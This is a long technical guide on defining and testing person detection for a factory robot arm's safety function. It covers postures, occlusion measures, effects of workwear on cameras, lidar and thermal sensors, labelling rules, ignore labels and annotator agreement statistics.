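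Tests of whether a system detects fallen people should also last as long as an unconscious worker might lie on the floor. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) compares two methods of processing radar signals from people lying almost still on the floor. In one recording, both methods located the person in frame 9, but only the paper's new method did so in frame 579. One correct detection after a fall is therefore weak evidence that a system will keep detecting the person.

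### Names, joint angles and heights

The simplest way to specify posture is to name it, as standing, bending, kneeling or lying. Workers and testers understand these words, but a single category can include postures that differ in important ways. Pezzementi and colleagues counted crouching as typical and standing on a ladder as unusual, so their result for typical postures does not show how many crouching people the detectors missed. Names also leave out the movements between postures, such as getting up from one knee.

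Joint angles give exact boundaries between postures. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used them to sort 194,909 pedestrians in street images. For each knee, its software measures the angle between the line from hip to knee and the line from knee to ankle, which is 0 degrees for a straight leg. If either knee bends by more than 12 degrees, or the legs are clearly apart, the pedestrian goes into the group that roughly corresponds to walking.

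The method puts a deep squat in the same group as an ordinary stride. Pedestrians in the other group, whose legs were straight and close together, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher on average across eight detectors. Because the first group combines squats with strides, this does not mean that crouching people are easy to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, which is that a flat image can hide a bend towards or away from the camera. When someone squats facing the camera, the hip, knee and ankle may lie almost in a line, and the software records a straight leg.

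Measuring angles against the vertical also requires knowing the vertical reliably. Agarwal and colleagues' software used the direction from a person's ankles to their pelvis as the upward direction. In images with kneeling or bent workers, this was sometimes almost opposite to the upward direction estimated from the surrounding scene. The cameras in the production hall are fixed, so the installer can measure the vertical once instead.

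A depth camera can measure the height of a body's highest point above the floor without locating any joints, even when the legs are out of sight. But a kneeling adult, a wheelchair user and a standing child may all reach 1.2 metres, and someone lying on a workbench may be as high as someone crouching beside it. When a worker bends over, the highest point may be the back, while the head is lower and closer to the robot arm.

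The builder can combine the three methods, using names to organise the test plan and heights and angles to decide which group a case belongs to. An entry could read: "Kneeling or crouching: at least one knee on the floor, or both knees bent by more than 90 degrees; highest point of the body 0.6 to 1.4 metres above the floor; torso at any angle; facing any direction; including the movements into and out of this posture." A final entry for all other postures prevents gaps between the groups by covering cases such as a worker climbing onto a pallet or hanging halfway out of a machine housing.

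### Measuring how much of a body is visible

Researchers disagree about when a person counts as heavily hidden. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) compares the categories used in public datasets. A half-hidden pedestrian falls in the middle of three groups in EuroCity Persons but counts as heavily hidden in CityPersons and Caltech Pedestrian. The percentage recorded as hidden also depends on what the annotators measure.

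The visible fraction by height is the visible height divided by the full height. CityPersons instead divides the area of a box around the visible part by the area of a box around the full body. To create the full box, annotators mark the top of the head and the point between the feet, guessing if necessary, and software draws a box whose width is 0.41 times its height.

A third measure counts visible body points. A common set has 17: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. Gilroy and colleagues convert these points into a percentage of body surface, using a rule doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. The head counts for 9 per cent, the upper and lower torso for 18 each, each arm for 9 and each leg for 18. A forearm counts for 4.5 per cent, but only if both the elbow and the wrist are visible.

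In the first case, a 1.8-metre worker stands behind a 1.2-metre crate and a camera views them from the side. The head and shoulders show above the crate, but the elbows do not. In the second case, a panel hides everything except a level forearm, and in the third, everything except a hand. The table is based on shoulders 50 centimetres wide, a forearm and hand together 45 centimetres long and 10 centimetres thick, and a hand 19 centimetres long.

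| What the camera sees | By height | By box area | By body points | By body surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker behind crate, facing camera | 33% | 23% | 41% | 27% |
| Same worker, back to camera | 33% | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Forearm and hand past a panel | 6% | 3% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Hand and wrist past a panel | 6% | 1% | 6% | 0% |

If at least 30 per cent of a person must be visible, the worker facing the camera counts when the builder measures height or body points, but not area or surface. Turning around hides the worker's eyes and nose and lowers the share of visible body points from 41 to 24 per cent, although the crate still covers the same part of the body. Raising the forearm to 45 degrees increases its box area from 3 to 11 per cent. The hand may be the part closest to the robot's gripper, but it counts as nothing when the builder measures surface.

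The aerial dataset *NOMAD* (2023) uses a finer rule. Annotators add up percentages for the visible body parts, giving half the value to any part that is less than half visible. A partly hidden forearm therefore counts, but the resulting percentage is small even though the forearm is in great danger.

The camera's position also changes the visible fraction. If a camera is 4 metres high and 4 metres horizontally from the far edge of the crate, its line of sight over that edge drops 70 centimetres for every metre behind the crate. If a worker stands 30 centimetres behind the edge, the camera shows only the part of them more than about 1 metre above the floor, which is 45 per cent of their height. Anyone specifying a visible fraction therefore needs to name the camera and state how the fraction is measured.

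### How detection falls as bodies disappear

*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) used the surface measure to test seven detectors on 820 people, who ranged from fully visible to 99 per cent hidden. The detectors generally began to find markedly fewer people once more than half of the body was hidden, though for RetinaNet the drop began at 30 per cent. Two others still performed well at up to 60 per cent, but produced roughly 100 times as many false detections as some of the other detectors. The decline appeared whether or not the head was visible, so a rule that only requires a visible head would not prevent it.

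The miss rate also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared pedestrians whose joints were visible with those whose joints were hidden. On average, a hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 points, a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist by 12.2, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 4.7. The worker behind the crate is therefore probably a difficult case for a camera at eye level, because the crate hides the whole lower body.

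The dataset also counts a joint as hidden when the person's own body covers it, so an "occluded" eye often belongs to someone who has turned away but whose whole head may still be visible. The small effect for the head is therefore not evidence that detectors can do without it, especially from above, where the camera may see only the head and shoulders.

### Why a minimum visible fraction is not a safe limit

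People, like detectors, have difficulty finding partly hidden bodies. In *Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024), participants searched drone images for a person using an on-screen magnifying glass. They found the person less often when less of the body was visible, even though they knew that every image contained someone. Pezzementi and colleagues excluded people who were less than 30 per cent visible from their main test set, partly because humans often cannot identify them in a single image.

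This is a fair reason to leave such cases out when comparing detectors, since nobody can expect a network to recognise a few ambiguous pixels. But it does not justify leaving them out of a safety function, which must also protect people whom an observer would miss. A limit of 30 per cent would exclude the reaching forearm by every measure in the table.

A minimum visible fraction is therefore unacceptable as a limit on who counts as a person, but it can be used to describe what the detector can do, provided that something else protects everyone who is less visible than that. For example, if workers can reach past a panel, a light curtain across the opening can detect a hand that the camera system would miss and stop the robot arm.

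For people who keep walking, the builder can convert the limit into an added distance. Suppose a worker 50 centimetres wide steps sideways from behind a pillar, and the detector works only when half of the body is visible. The worker moves 25 centimetres into view before the detector can respond, so the builder must extend the detection zone by 25 centimetres. Extending the zone does not help when a worker kneels behind a pallet and stays half hidden.

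### Finding joints and body parts

Kurzidem and colleagues name pose estimation as a possible remedy for both unusual postures and hidden bodies, but they give no test results for it. In Agarwal and colleagues' software, the estimates of joint positions were most often too uncertain for the postures where a remedy is needed. That software also estimates poses only for people whom a person detector has already found, so it cannot recover someone the detector has missed.

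A pose network also doesn't necessarily learn from more varied people than a network that detects whole bodies. Bricher and Müller trained their pose network on the same public photo collection, MS COCO, as their networks for finding and outlining whole bodies. If crouching workers are rare in that collection, all three networks had few examples of them to learn from.

Hidden joints also make distances harder to measure. A pose network may estimate the position of a wrist behind a panel, but the depth camera measures the distance to the panel at that point. Bricher and Müller reject implausibly small depth values and average the rest over a small window, for instance 10 by 10 pixels. This reduces random errors, but if the panel fills the window, the average is still the distance to the panel. Their body part segmentation instead uses the nearest pixel in each body part, which they consider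 more robust, but in their tests it could also miss an arm entirely.

Part-based detection can recognise a head, hand or leg without seeing the rest of the person, so in principle it suits the reaching arm best. But the builder has to define and label each part, and decide what should happen when the system mistakes a glove on a table for a hand. In a stop function, an occasional false stop for a glove is acceptable, because ignoring lone hands to prevent it would also mean missing the reaching arm.

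A detector designed for partly hidden pedestrians can miss more people than a general one. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' comparison, MGAN, which was built for this purpose, missed 41.9 per cent of all pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 0.25, and its miss rate was 31.8 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden. Cascade R-CNN, a general detector trained on several large datasets, missed 5.6 per cent, and its miss rate was 6.4 points higher when the ankle was hidden. The comparison does not include false detections, so Cascade R-CNN may also report more people who are not there. Still, the builder should test a broadly trained general detector before choosing a specialised one.

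### Adding cameras and following people over time

When extra cameras are added to cover the areas behind obstacles, their positions matter more than their number. The camera in the crate example cannot see the floor for 1.7 metres behind the crate. A body lying on the floor and 30 centimetres high is completely hidden anywhere within the first 1.3 metres, although a standing worker would be easy to see there. Two cameras on the same side of the crate may both miss the person on the floor.

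The builder should therefore check lines of sight for low postures as well as standing ones. For each position in the detection zone, the check should cover body heights such as 0.3, 1 and 1.8 metres, with the robot arm extended and loaded vehicles in their usual places. Where no camera has a clear view, the builder can move a camera, keep crates out of that area or install another kind of sensor.

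Tracking uses earlier images to follow a person through later ones, so it can bridge a short gap in detection when a worker passes behind a pillar. In the crane study, Jayawickrama and colleagues' trackers reported a person only after at least two matching detections and removed anyone they had not matched for more than three frames. The test recordings had three frames per second, so a worker who knelt down and became undetectable would have been removed after little more than a second. The trackers also used a constant-speed model of motion, which is wrong for someone who has just stopped to tie a shoe.

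A tracker for the robot arm should instead treat a lost person like unexplained movement, and keep them on the list until they leave or somebody resets the system. A false detection can then hold the arm still until somebody resets the system, so this rule works only if false detections are rare. It also helps only with people the detector has found at least once, and the detector may never find the mechanic on the wheeled board.

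## Specifying protective clothing and other unusual appearance

The model definition covers people in any clothing, but clothing can hide most of the features a detector uses to recognise a person. A hooded protective suit covers skin and hair and makes the body look like one loose shape. A welding mask covers the face with a flat, dark plate, and a respirator changes the outline of the head.

Kurzidem and colleagues list "unexpected appearance", such as fire protection suits and uniforms, as a cause of misses, along with occlusion and unusual postures. They attribute these misses to training datasets with little variety in clothing and protective gear. Their test images include fully covered people, but they published no separate miss rate for them. They suggest adding people in unusual clothing to the training data but have not yet reported whether this helps.

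### How clothing affects each type of sensor

For a colour camera, the effect of a garment depends on what is behind it. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes a search for groups of people on whom three vision models performed badly. Clothing colour recurred among the weakest groups for two of the models, whose test images included many night-time or largely grey street scenes. The third model was tested on brighter railway scenes, and its main weakness was related to age. Grey overalls may therefore be hard to detect in front of a grey machine but easy to detect in front of a white wall, so a clothing specification should also state the background.

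Dark fabric can weaken the signal of lidars and of depth cameras that rely on reflected infrared light. Fabric that reflects 2 per cent of this light, the lowest value in IEC TS 62998-3, returns a twentieth as much light as fabric that reflects 40 per cent. In *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Arora, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) recorded 17 people assembling pipe couplings beside a robot arm. Each person completed six trials, three of them in a high-visibility jacket. Dark clothes left holes in the lidar data even at close range. For one person wearing a vest over black cotton, only the vest returned any points.

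Such holes can also make a person seem farther away. Arora and colleagues' system sets the robot's speed by its distance from the nearest measured point on the person. If a dark sleeve and glove return nothing, that point may be on the vest, and the hand could be half a metre closer to the robot than the system calculates. Some fabrics that look black reflect infrared light well, so the builder cannot judge this risk by eye and needs to measure each garment at the sensor's wavelength.

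Thermal cameras have difficulty detecting people in warm clothing, because insulation keeps the outer surface close to air temperature. If the skin is at 33 °C and the air at 5 °C, a simple heat-flow estimate puts the outside of a thin shirt about 16 degrees above air temperature, but the outside of a thick cold-store suit only about 5 degrees above. A detection threshold chosen with people in shirts could therefore miss someone in the suit. Ordinary clothing affects radar much less, as the tests with a child dummy in black cotton showed, so radar can help where the other sensors miss people in dark or insulating clothes.

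### Braking tests with reflective clothing

High-visibility clothing has retroreflective strips, which send light back towards its source. They look very bright to a driver because the headlights are close to the driver's eyes. The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested whether the strips also help automatic braking systems (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). Researchers drove three 2023-model cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark, and varied the dummy's clothing and the light on the crossing.

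The table shows how much two of the cars slowed on average with low-beam headlights, as a percentage of their initial speed.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda CX-5, unlit | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 9 | 39 | 30 | 31 | 84 |
| Black with reflective jacket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
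| White | 0 | 95 | 62 | 38 | 33 | 32 |

Neither car slowed for the dummy with strips on its limbs, in a pattern similar to that on road workers' clothing. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in every run except one. The dummy wore these strips in that run, and the car still slowed by 82 per cent. David Kidd, who led the study, thinks the moving strips probably interfered with the sensors, but IIHS does not know the cause. A camera set for a dark scene might overexpose the strips, or the network might receive an image of separate bright bars with no body visible between them.

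The effect of lighting also depended on clothing. More light improved the Mazda's performance when the dummy wore black but not when it wore white. A builder who tested all the clothes under one light level, and all the light levels with one set of clothes, would have missed this.

The IIHS test put the strips on black clothes, whereas workwear is usually bright orange or yellow. The American motoring association AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) used a high-visibility shirt and trousers and newer cars than the IIHS test, with five runs for each condition. The clothing did not make the braking systems perform worse by day, but the results at night varied by car.

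| Car | Dummy avoided at night, ordinary clothes | Dummy avoided at night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In total, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes, but these totals do not show how differently the Honda performed. It responded in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes and gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five with high-visibility clothes. Five runs are too few to be sure that the clothing was responsible. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothes runs by chance one time in twelve.

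The percentages do not apply to a factory. Both studies measured braking by whole cars, where a late detection or a cautious braking rule can have the same result as a missed detection. The dummies also walked upright across the road, whereas a ceiling camera shows mostly heads and shoulders.

The position of the light source matters more for the production hall. Ceiling lamps are usually some distance from the cameras, so for a colour camera the hall resembles the daytime tests, in which reflective clothing did no harm. But a depth camera with an infrared lamp beside its lens resembles a car with its headlights on. Kurzidem and colleagues record both colour and depth images, so the same vest could be harmless in the colour images but spoil the depth images. The builder should test the hall's own vests with each sensor and report the results separately.

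### Detectors that learn the vest

The opposite error occurs when a network relies on safety clothing to recognise people. *Target Detection of Safety Protective Gear Using the Improved YOLOv5* (2024) uses a public dataset of railway workers with 7,974 labels for people, 7,884 for reflective vests and 6,516 for helmets. That is about 99 vests for every 100 people. A network that found only people in vests would miss roughly 1 per cent of the people in such a dataset, so training would do little to correct the error and a test on similar images would hardly reveal it. The same network could miss most visitors who enter the hall in a shirt or suit. The label counts do not show that any network has learned this shortcut.

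Public data also cover some kinds of protective equipment poorly. According to *Action Recognition based Industrial Safety Violation Detection* (2024), most available datasets come from construction and concentrate on hard hats and safety clothing. In the paper's manufacturing footage, welding helmets were harder to detect than ordinary safety helmets. This result is for detecting helmets, so it does not show whether a person detector would miss a welder wearing one.

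Comparing different people is a weak way to find out whether a detector relies on clothing as a shortcut. *Real-time Robotics Situation Awareness for Accident Prevention in Industry* (2024) describes a mobile robot that was used to detect vests and helmets on one man and one woman, each with and without the equipment. The results were worse for the woman, and the researchers suspected that her long hair made the helmet harder to detect. But two people differ in more than their hair, so the comparison cannot confirm the cause.

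A swap test changes only a person's clothing. Agarwal and colleagues came close to this with a detector they had fine-tuned on only 200 images from a public dataset of protective equipment. When they replaced the standing figures in their rendered scenes with different ones, the detector's success rate rose by about 17 percentage points. The new figures had different bodies as well as different clothes, so the increase cannot be attributed to clothing. A builder can adapt the method by changing the outfit on the same body.

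A network may respond differently to rendered clothes than to real ones, so real people should repeat the test with the arm disabled. Each person walks the same marked path in ordinary clothes, with a vest, with a helmet, with both, and in a full protective suit. The order of the outfits should vary between people so that a gradual change in daylight isn't mistaken for an effect of clothing.

Suppose people make 100 pairs of approaches, each pair consisting of one approach with a vest and one without. The detector finds the person both times in 90 pairs, only with the vest in 8, only without it in 1, and neither time in 1. It therefore misses 2 per cent of approaches with the vest and 9 per cent without. The nine pairs with different results are the most informative. If the vest made no difference, they would split at least this strongly in its favour in only about one in fifty tests.

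The tester should also hang a vest and helmet on a stand. If the detector reports a person, the clothing alone is enough to trigger it. This error causes only a false stop, but it is a good reason to look more closely at the results for people without vests. The usual remedy is to add training images of the same people in other clothes. The builder should then repeat the swap test with people and outfits that were not in the training data.

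### A clothing inventory for the site

No general list of workwear will fit every factory. *DICL-Qwen3VL* (2026), a paper on detecting workwear on indoor building sites, points out that work clothes vary with the company, the project stage and the job. The builder of the robot arm can start from the hall's rules on protective equipment, which state who must wear what and where.

These rules are a starting point for the inventory, which also has to include people who break them and people they were not written for. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that all mandatory occupational safety regulations apply in their hall, but a worker who has taken off a helmet is still a person whom the arm must not strike.

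| Where to look | Examples | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Protective-equipment rules | Overalls, welding masks, respirators, hooded chemical suits | Hidden face and outline; strips that overexpose depth images |
| Breaches of the rules | No vest, vest under a coat, helmet carried in the hand | Reliance on safety clothing |
| Seasons | Winter coats, wet rainwear, shorts | Weak heat signal; changed reflectance |
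| Contractors and visitors | Other firms' colours, office suits, long dresses, headscarves | Clothing absent from the training data |
| Rescuers | Firefighting suits, breathing apparatus, rescue blankets | Full covering; reflective surfaces |

Staff can check the list against what people wear. Cleaners and night-shift workers may dress differently from the people developers meet during the day, and staff can check what visiting drivers wear at the goods entrance.

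Each entry should be precise enough for another tester to reproduce. An entry might read, "White disposable suit, hood up, with full-face respirator and gloves; new and soiled; in front of the white wall and the grey machine housing; reflectance measured at the depth camera's wavelength." Garments that people wear together belong in the same entry, because a detector may find someone wearing only a hood or only a respirator but miss someone wearing both.

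The clothing inventory records which clothes the builder has tested. It does not determine who counts as a person, so the robot arm must still stop for someone in a carnival costume. The purchasing department should tell the safety engineer before it orders new workwear, because a change of supplier could alter the colour, infrared reflectance and pattern of reflective strips on every worker at once. A swap test with one sample of the new clothing would cost little.

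The builder can connect the fire alarm to the arm's stop function so that the arm has already stopped when rescuers arrive. Their safety should not depend on the system recognizing them, because smoke can block the cameras and nobody will check a firefighter's suit against a list during a fire.

### Vests, fabrics and tags as detection aids

The operator of the hall could require clothing that is easy to detect, so that the detector doesn't have to cope with all kinds of clothing. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* reports a detailed test of this approach. Everyone near the project's large orchard vehicle had to wear a high-visibility vest. The vehicle's lidar gave each returning beam a brightness value, with 0 to 100 for ordinary surfaces and 101 to 255 for retroreflectors. A simple program treated every point with a value above 100 as part of a vest, and slowed or stopped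 the vehicle if the vest was too close. The vest's retroreflective strips often returned no distance, so the program used the points around them instead.

The vehicle stopped in all 50 trials in which people either walked up to it wearing vests or threw vests at it. In a separate set of 863 recorded instances of people wearing vests, the program detected everyone within 4 metres and a smaller share of those farther away. It made no false detections in more than 20,000 lidar frames from a drive around an orchard. A factory has many more retroreflectors, such as safety signs, floor markings and reflectors on vehicles, so the builder would have to count false detections again there.

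The spacing of the lidar beams explains the limit of about 4 metres. At a distance *r*, neighbouring beams are 2*r* × tan(*α*/2) apart, where *α* is the angle between them. A strip at least as wide as this gap will always meet a beam. For a vertical strip 5 centimetres wide and beams 0.8 degrees apart, this holds up to 3.6 metres, which is beyond the vehicle's stopping distance of 1.4 metres.

However, the lidar's beams were 2 degrees apart vertically, which reduces the guaranteed distance for a horizontal strip of the same width to 1.4 metres. The detection zone around the robot arm has a radius of at least 2.4 metres. With the same lidar at the arm's base, a vest with only horizontal strips could go undetected in the outer metre of the zone. A rule that people must wear "a vest" should therefore also specify the width and direction of the strips.

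Ordinary fabric can also indicate a person. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) describes a camera that measures light at four wavelengths and classifies each pixel as clothing or background, regardless of the body's shape. It detected 71 of 84 garments in clear outdoor light. In simulated disaster scenes, its average precision (a score that combines misses and false detections) was 93.5 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent for the best conventional detector. These scenes contained empty clothes laid on the ground, so the score measures how well fabric was detected. In ordinary scenes with people, the camera scored 34 per cent and the best conventional detector 97.8 per cent. The camera had trouble when clothes resembled the background, and often merged people who stood close together. Ono recommends it as a complement to conventional detectors.

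The main weakness of requiring vests is that people may enter without one. The orchard project's risk assessment required PL d during research but PL e for a commercial vehicle, partly because untrained people might approach it out of curiosity. These people are also the least likely to be wearing a vest. A crate or coat can also hide the reflective strips, and according to the thesis, some vests may not reflect enough light.

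A small number of people without vests can account for most of the misses. Suppose that people approach the arm 1,000 times, including 20 times without a vest, and that the detector misses 1 in 1,000 approaches by people with vests and 1 in 10 by people without. It would miss about three approaches, two of them by people without vests. Tests only on people with vests would predict one miss. If the detector detected only vests, it would miss all 20 approaches by people without them.

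Radio tags have the same weakness, although a camera can at least show that a vest is missing. If a worker leaves a tag in a locker or its battery runs out, the system receives the same signal as it would from an empty hall. A tag on a forgotten jacket can also keep the arm stopped for hours.

The system may therefore slow or stop the arm because it detects a vest or tag, but it must never keep the arm running because it detects neither. It can also stop the arm when it detects a person without a vest, as the orchard thesis proposes for its vehicle. The builder should set the detector's requirements as if nobody wore a vest, and can then count any improvement from vests as extra margin.

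## Turning the definition into labelling rules

The model definition for the robot arm states who counts as a person, but annotators also need instructions for labelling what they see in an image, such as where to draw a box, how to mark a partly visible body and what to enter when they cannot identify a shape. These instructions affect the test as much as the training, because a missed person counts as an error only if annotators marked that person.

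### What to mark

The simplest rule is to mark every person in the image, wherever they are. Guidelines for driving data sometimes ask only for "relevant" pedestrians. One expert interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) recalled a project that never strictly defined the word, so annotators interpreted it differently. In the production hall, software can calculate from the depth images whether a marked person was in the detection zone, so annotators do not have to judge this.

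Having fewer classes also prevents disputes. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) describe a common rule for street scenes, under which a person with a bicycle is a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground and a rider otherwise. The rule fails when the feet are hidden. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which contains street images from 31 cities, classifies wheelchair users as riders. The arm must stop for all these people, so its dataset needs only one class, "person", and annotators can record posture or equipment in separate tags.

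Annotators also need to know whether a box should cover the whole body or only the visible part. The EuroCity annotators estimated the full body when an object hid part of it, but not when the edge of the image cut it off. In *CrowdHuman* (2018), each person has three boxes, for the full body, the visible part and the head.

Labelling the full body can turn a correct detection into a miss. Suppose the detector's box exactly fits the visible 60 centimetres of the 1.8-metre worker behind the crate. If the label covers the full body and both boxes are equally wide, their overlap is only a third of their combined area. The usual scoring rule requires at least half, so the worker counts as missed even though the arm would have stopped. The builder should therefore score detections against the visible part and keep the full-body box as an estimate of where the rest of the worker is.

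The table gives a possible set of rules for the hall.

| What the annotator sees | What to draw | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Worker partly behind an object | One box for the visible part, one for the estimated body | What hides the rest |
| Only a hand or a boot | Box around it, whatever its size | Which body part |
| Body cut off by the edge of the image | Box up to the edge | "Cut off" |
| People too close together to separate | One box around the group | The smallest number certainly present |
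| Person with a wheelchair or carried object | Separate boxes for the person and the object | That the two belong together |
| Mannequin, humanoid robot, poster or reflection | Box around it | What it is |
| Shape that may be a person | Box around it | "Can't tell" |

Setting a minimum size for labels is risky. The EuroCity benchmark excludes people less than 20 pixels tall from scoring. If a ceiling camera shows one metre as 100 pixels, a 19-centimetre hand is 19 pixels long. The same limit applied to visible body parts would remove that hand from the test even if it were next to the gripper. Groups are less of a problem here than in street scenes, because the robot arm has to stop whether a bounding box contains two people or three.

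The last column records what an object is, and software then applies the definition to decide whether it counts as a person. *WiderPerson* (2019) combines different facts in one label. Its class of "partially-visible persons" includes both heavily hidden people and people in unusual poses, so a tester cannot tell from the label alone which of the two groups a detector handles poorly.

### When one image does not show the truth

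Schwirten and colleagues show a blurred street figure that nobody can identify with certainty from a single image. They note that following the figure through a sequence of images could show what it is, but public datasets usually lack such sequences. The builder of the robot arm has them because three cameras record the same hall continuously.

Suppose a worker kneels behind a pallet for three seconds and then stands up. At ten images a second, one camera records about thirty images with nobody visible. An annotator who sees these images separately will label them empty, while one who can play the sequence or check the other two camera views will know that the worker never left. If the test uses the first annotator's labels, it will count about thirty dangerous missed detections as correct results.

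Annotators should therefore make two entries for each person. The first records that the person is present and where, based on all cameras and on earlier and later images. The second records what the camera being labelled shows of them, which may be nothing. Testers need the first entry to judge the safety function. Developers should train the detector on the second, because a "person" box around a pallet that hides someone would teach the network to report pallets.

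Kurzidem and colleagues report 7,532 person annotations in 2,520 test frames but do not give their labelling rules. The total could include workers who were out of one camera's view, or only those visible in each image. Anyone comparing another detector with theirs would need to know which.

It is fair to show annotators more than the detector receives, because the test is meant to establish whether the arm stops for people who are there, including a worker behind a pallet. To find out how often a single image is not enough, one annotator can judge each image alone before opening the sequence, and save both answers.

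### Recording doubt

Many guides do not tell annotators what to do when they are unsure. A practitioner interviewed for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) asked whether it was better to mark a doubtful object as unclear, since "maybe it's worse to be wrong than to be not sure". Some projects also limit the time per image, which gives annotators a reason to guess.

A third answer, "can't tell", solves part of the problem. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) offered it when they rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a public set of street images. They also split the question "Is this a pedestrian?" into two simpler ones. For each box, they asked eleven people whether the object was a real human and eleven what the person was doing. They then multiplied the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "walking, running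 or standing" to give each box a soft label, a score between 0 and 1.

Multiplying the two shares suits a pedestrian dataset but not the robot arm. If ten of eleven people see a human and only three of eleven think the person is upright, the score is 0.91 × 0.27 = 0.25. The score is low because of the person's posture, even though almost everyone agrees that a human is present. For the arm, only the share of people who see a human should decide whether the box contains a person.

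Schwirten and colleagues measure doubt with a formula that simplifies to

ambiguity = 1 − |yes − no| / all answers

where "yes" and "no" are the numbers of people who gave each answer. Seven "yes", two "no" and two "can't tell" give 1 − 5/11 = 0.55. Exchanging the "yes" and "no" answers gives the same score, although now only two people see a human. The builder should therefore keep the counts as well as the score. Two people out of eleven who see a boot under a tarpaulin are reason enough to check the other cameras.

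### Ignore labels

An ignore label removes part of an image from scoring, so the test counts neither misses nor false detections there. Such labels are common, and Zhang and colleagues list 13,172 ignore regions and 35,016 persons in CityPersons, though the ignore regions include fake humans such as posters.

Ignoring doubtful regions during training makes sense, because a network trained to treat them as background may learn to miss half-hidden people. When Zhang and colleagues stopped their detector from learning from these regions, its average miss rate on another street dataset fell by 1.33 percentage points.

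Labelling unclear persons as "ignore" can hide most of a detector's misses in a safety test. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 persons, of whom 940 are clear in the image and 60 are unclear but confirmed by another camera. The detector misses 10 of the clear persons and 30 of the unclear ones. Ignoring the unclear persons leaves out three quarters of the misses and gives a miss rate of 10/940, or 1.1 per cent. Counting them gives 40/1,000, or 4.0 per cent.

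Ignore labels often remove from scoring the people this detector is most likely to miss. The EuroCity scoring ignores people who are sitting, lying down or behind glass. Schwirten and colleagues found that figures in the same dataset were more likely to be among the most ambiguous if much of the body was hidden. When they removed ambiguous figures from the test data, every score improved.

Schwirten and colleagues also trained a detector without the most ambiguous figures. Because the dataset has only one label per figure, another network had to estimate how annotators would have answered. The detector produced fewer false detections but missed slightly more people in every test, especially people who were partly hidden. They recommend removing highly ambiguous data, including for safety-critical uses, after checking which kinds of cases would be lost. This advice suits the arm poorly, because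 a miss can injure someone, while a false detection only stops production.

A test report for the arm should state how many cases were unclear and give the miss rate with and without them. If no camera image shows whether a shape was a person, it counts as a person under the model definition. "Ignore" labels remain useful for people far outside the detection zone, whom the safety function does not have to detect.

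### 94 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.63

To check whether the rules are clear, the builder can have two annotators judge the same images without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they judge 1,000 image crops (small sections cut from larger images) with these results.

| | Second annotator: person | Second annotator: not a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: person | 880 | 30 | 910 |
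| First annotator: not a person | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 crops, so their raw agreement is 94 per cent. But most crops show a person, and two annotators who answered "person" most of the time without looking would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator answers "person" for 91 per cent of the crops, so by chance both would answer "person" for 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8 per cent of them and "not a person" for 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 83.6 per cent, and κ = (0.940 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.63, which means the annotators achieved 10.4 of the 16.4 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance.

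The first annotator gave the rarer answer, "not a person", for 90 crops, and the second saw a person in 30 of those. If the detector's developers had used only the first annotator's labels, a third of the crops labelled "not a person" would have been ones in which the second annotator saw a person.

Even researchers sometimes confuse kappa with raw agreement. Saeeda and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.8 for their interview coding as 80 per cent agreement. For the crops above, if the totals for each answer stayed the same, a kappa of 0.8 would require about 96.7 per cent raw agreement. Raw agreement of 80 per cent would give a kappa of about −0.22, which is worse than chance.

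A kappa of 0.63 does not by itself show whether the labels are good enough. Kappa depends on how many difficult crops the sample contains, and it gives a dispute over a distant shadow the same weight as one over a hand beside the gripper. The builder learns more by looking through the 60 disputed crops. If 40 of them show people carrying boxes, the guide needs a better rule for carried objects.

### Errors that agreement does not reveal

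Two annotators can agree on a wrong label, so a high kappa does not guarantee that the labels are correct. Kappa also covers only the crops they judged, so it does not account for people for whom nobody drew a box.

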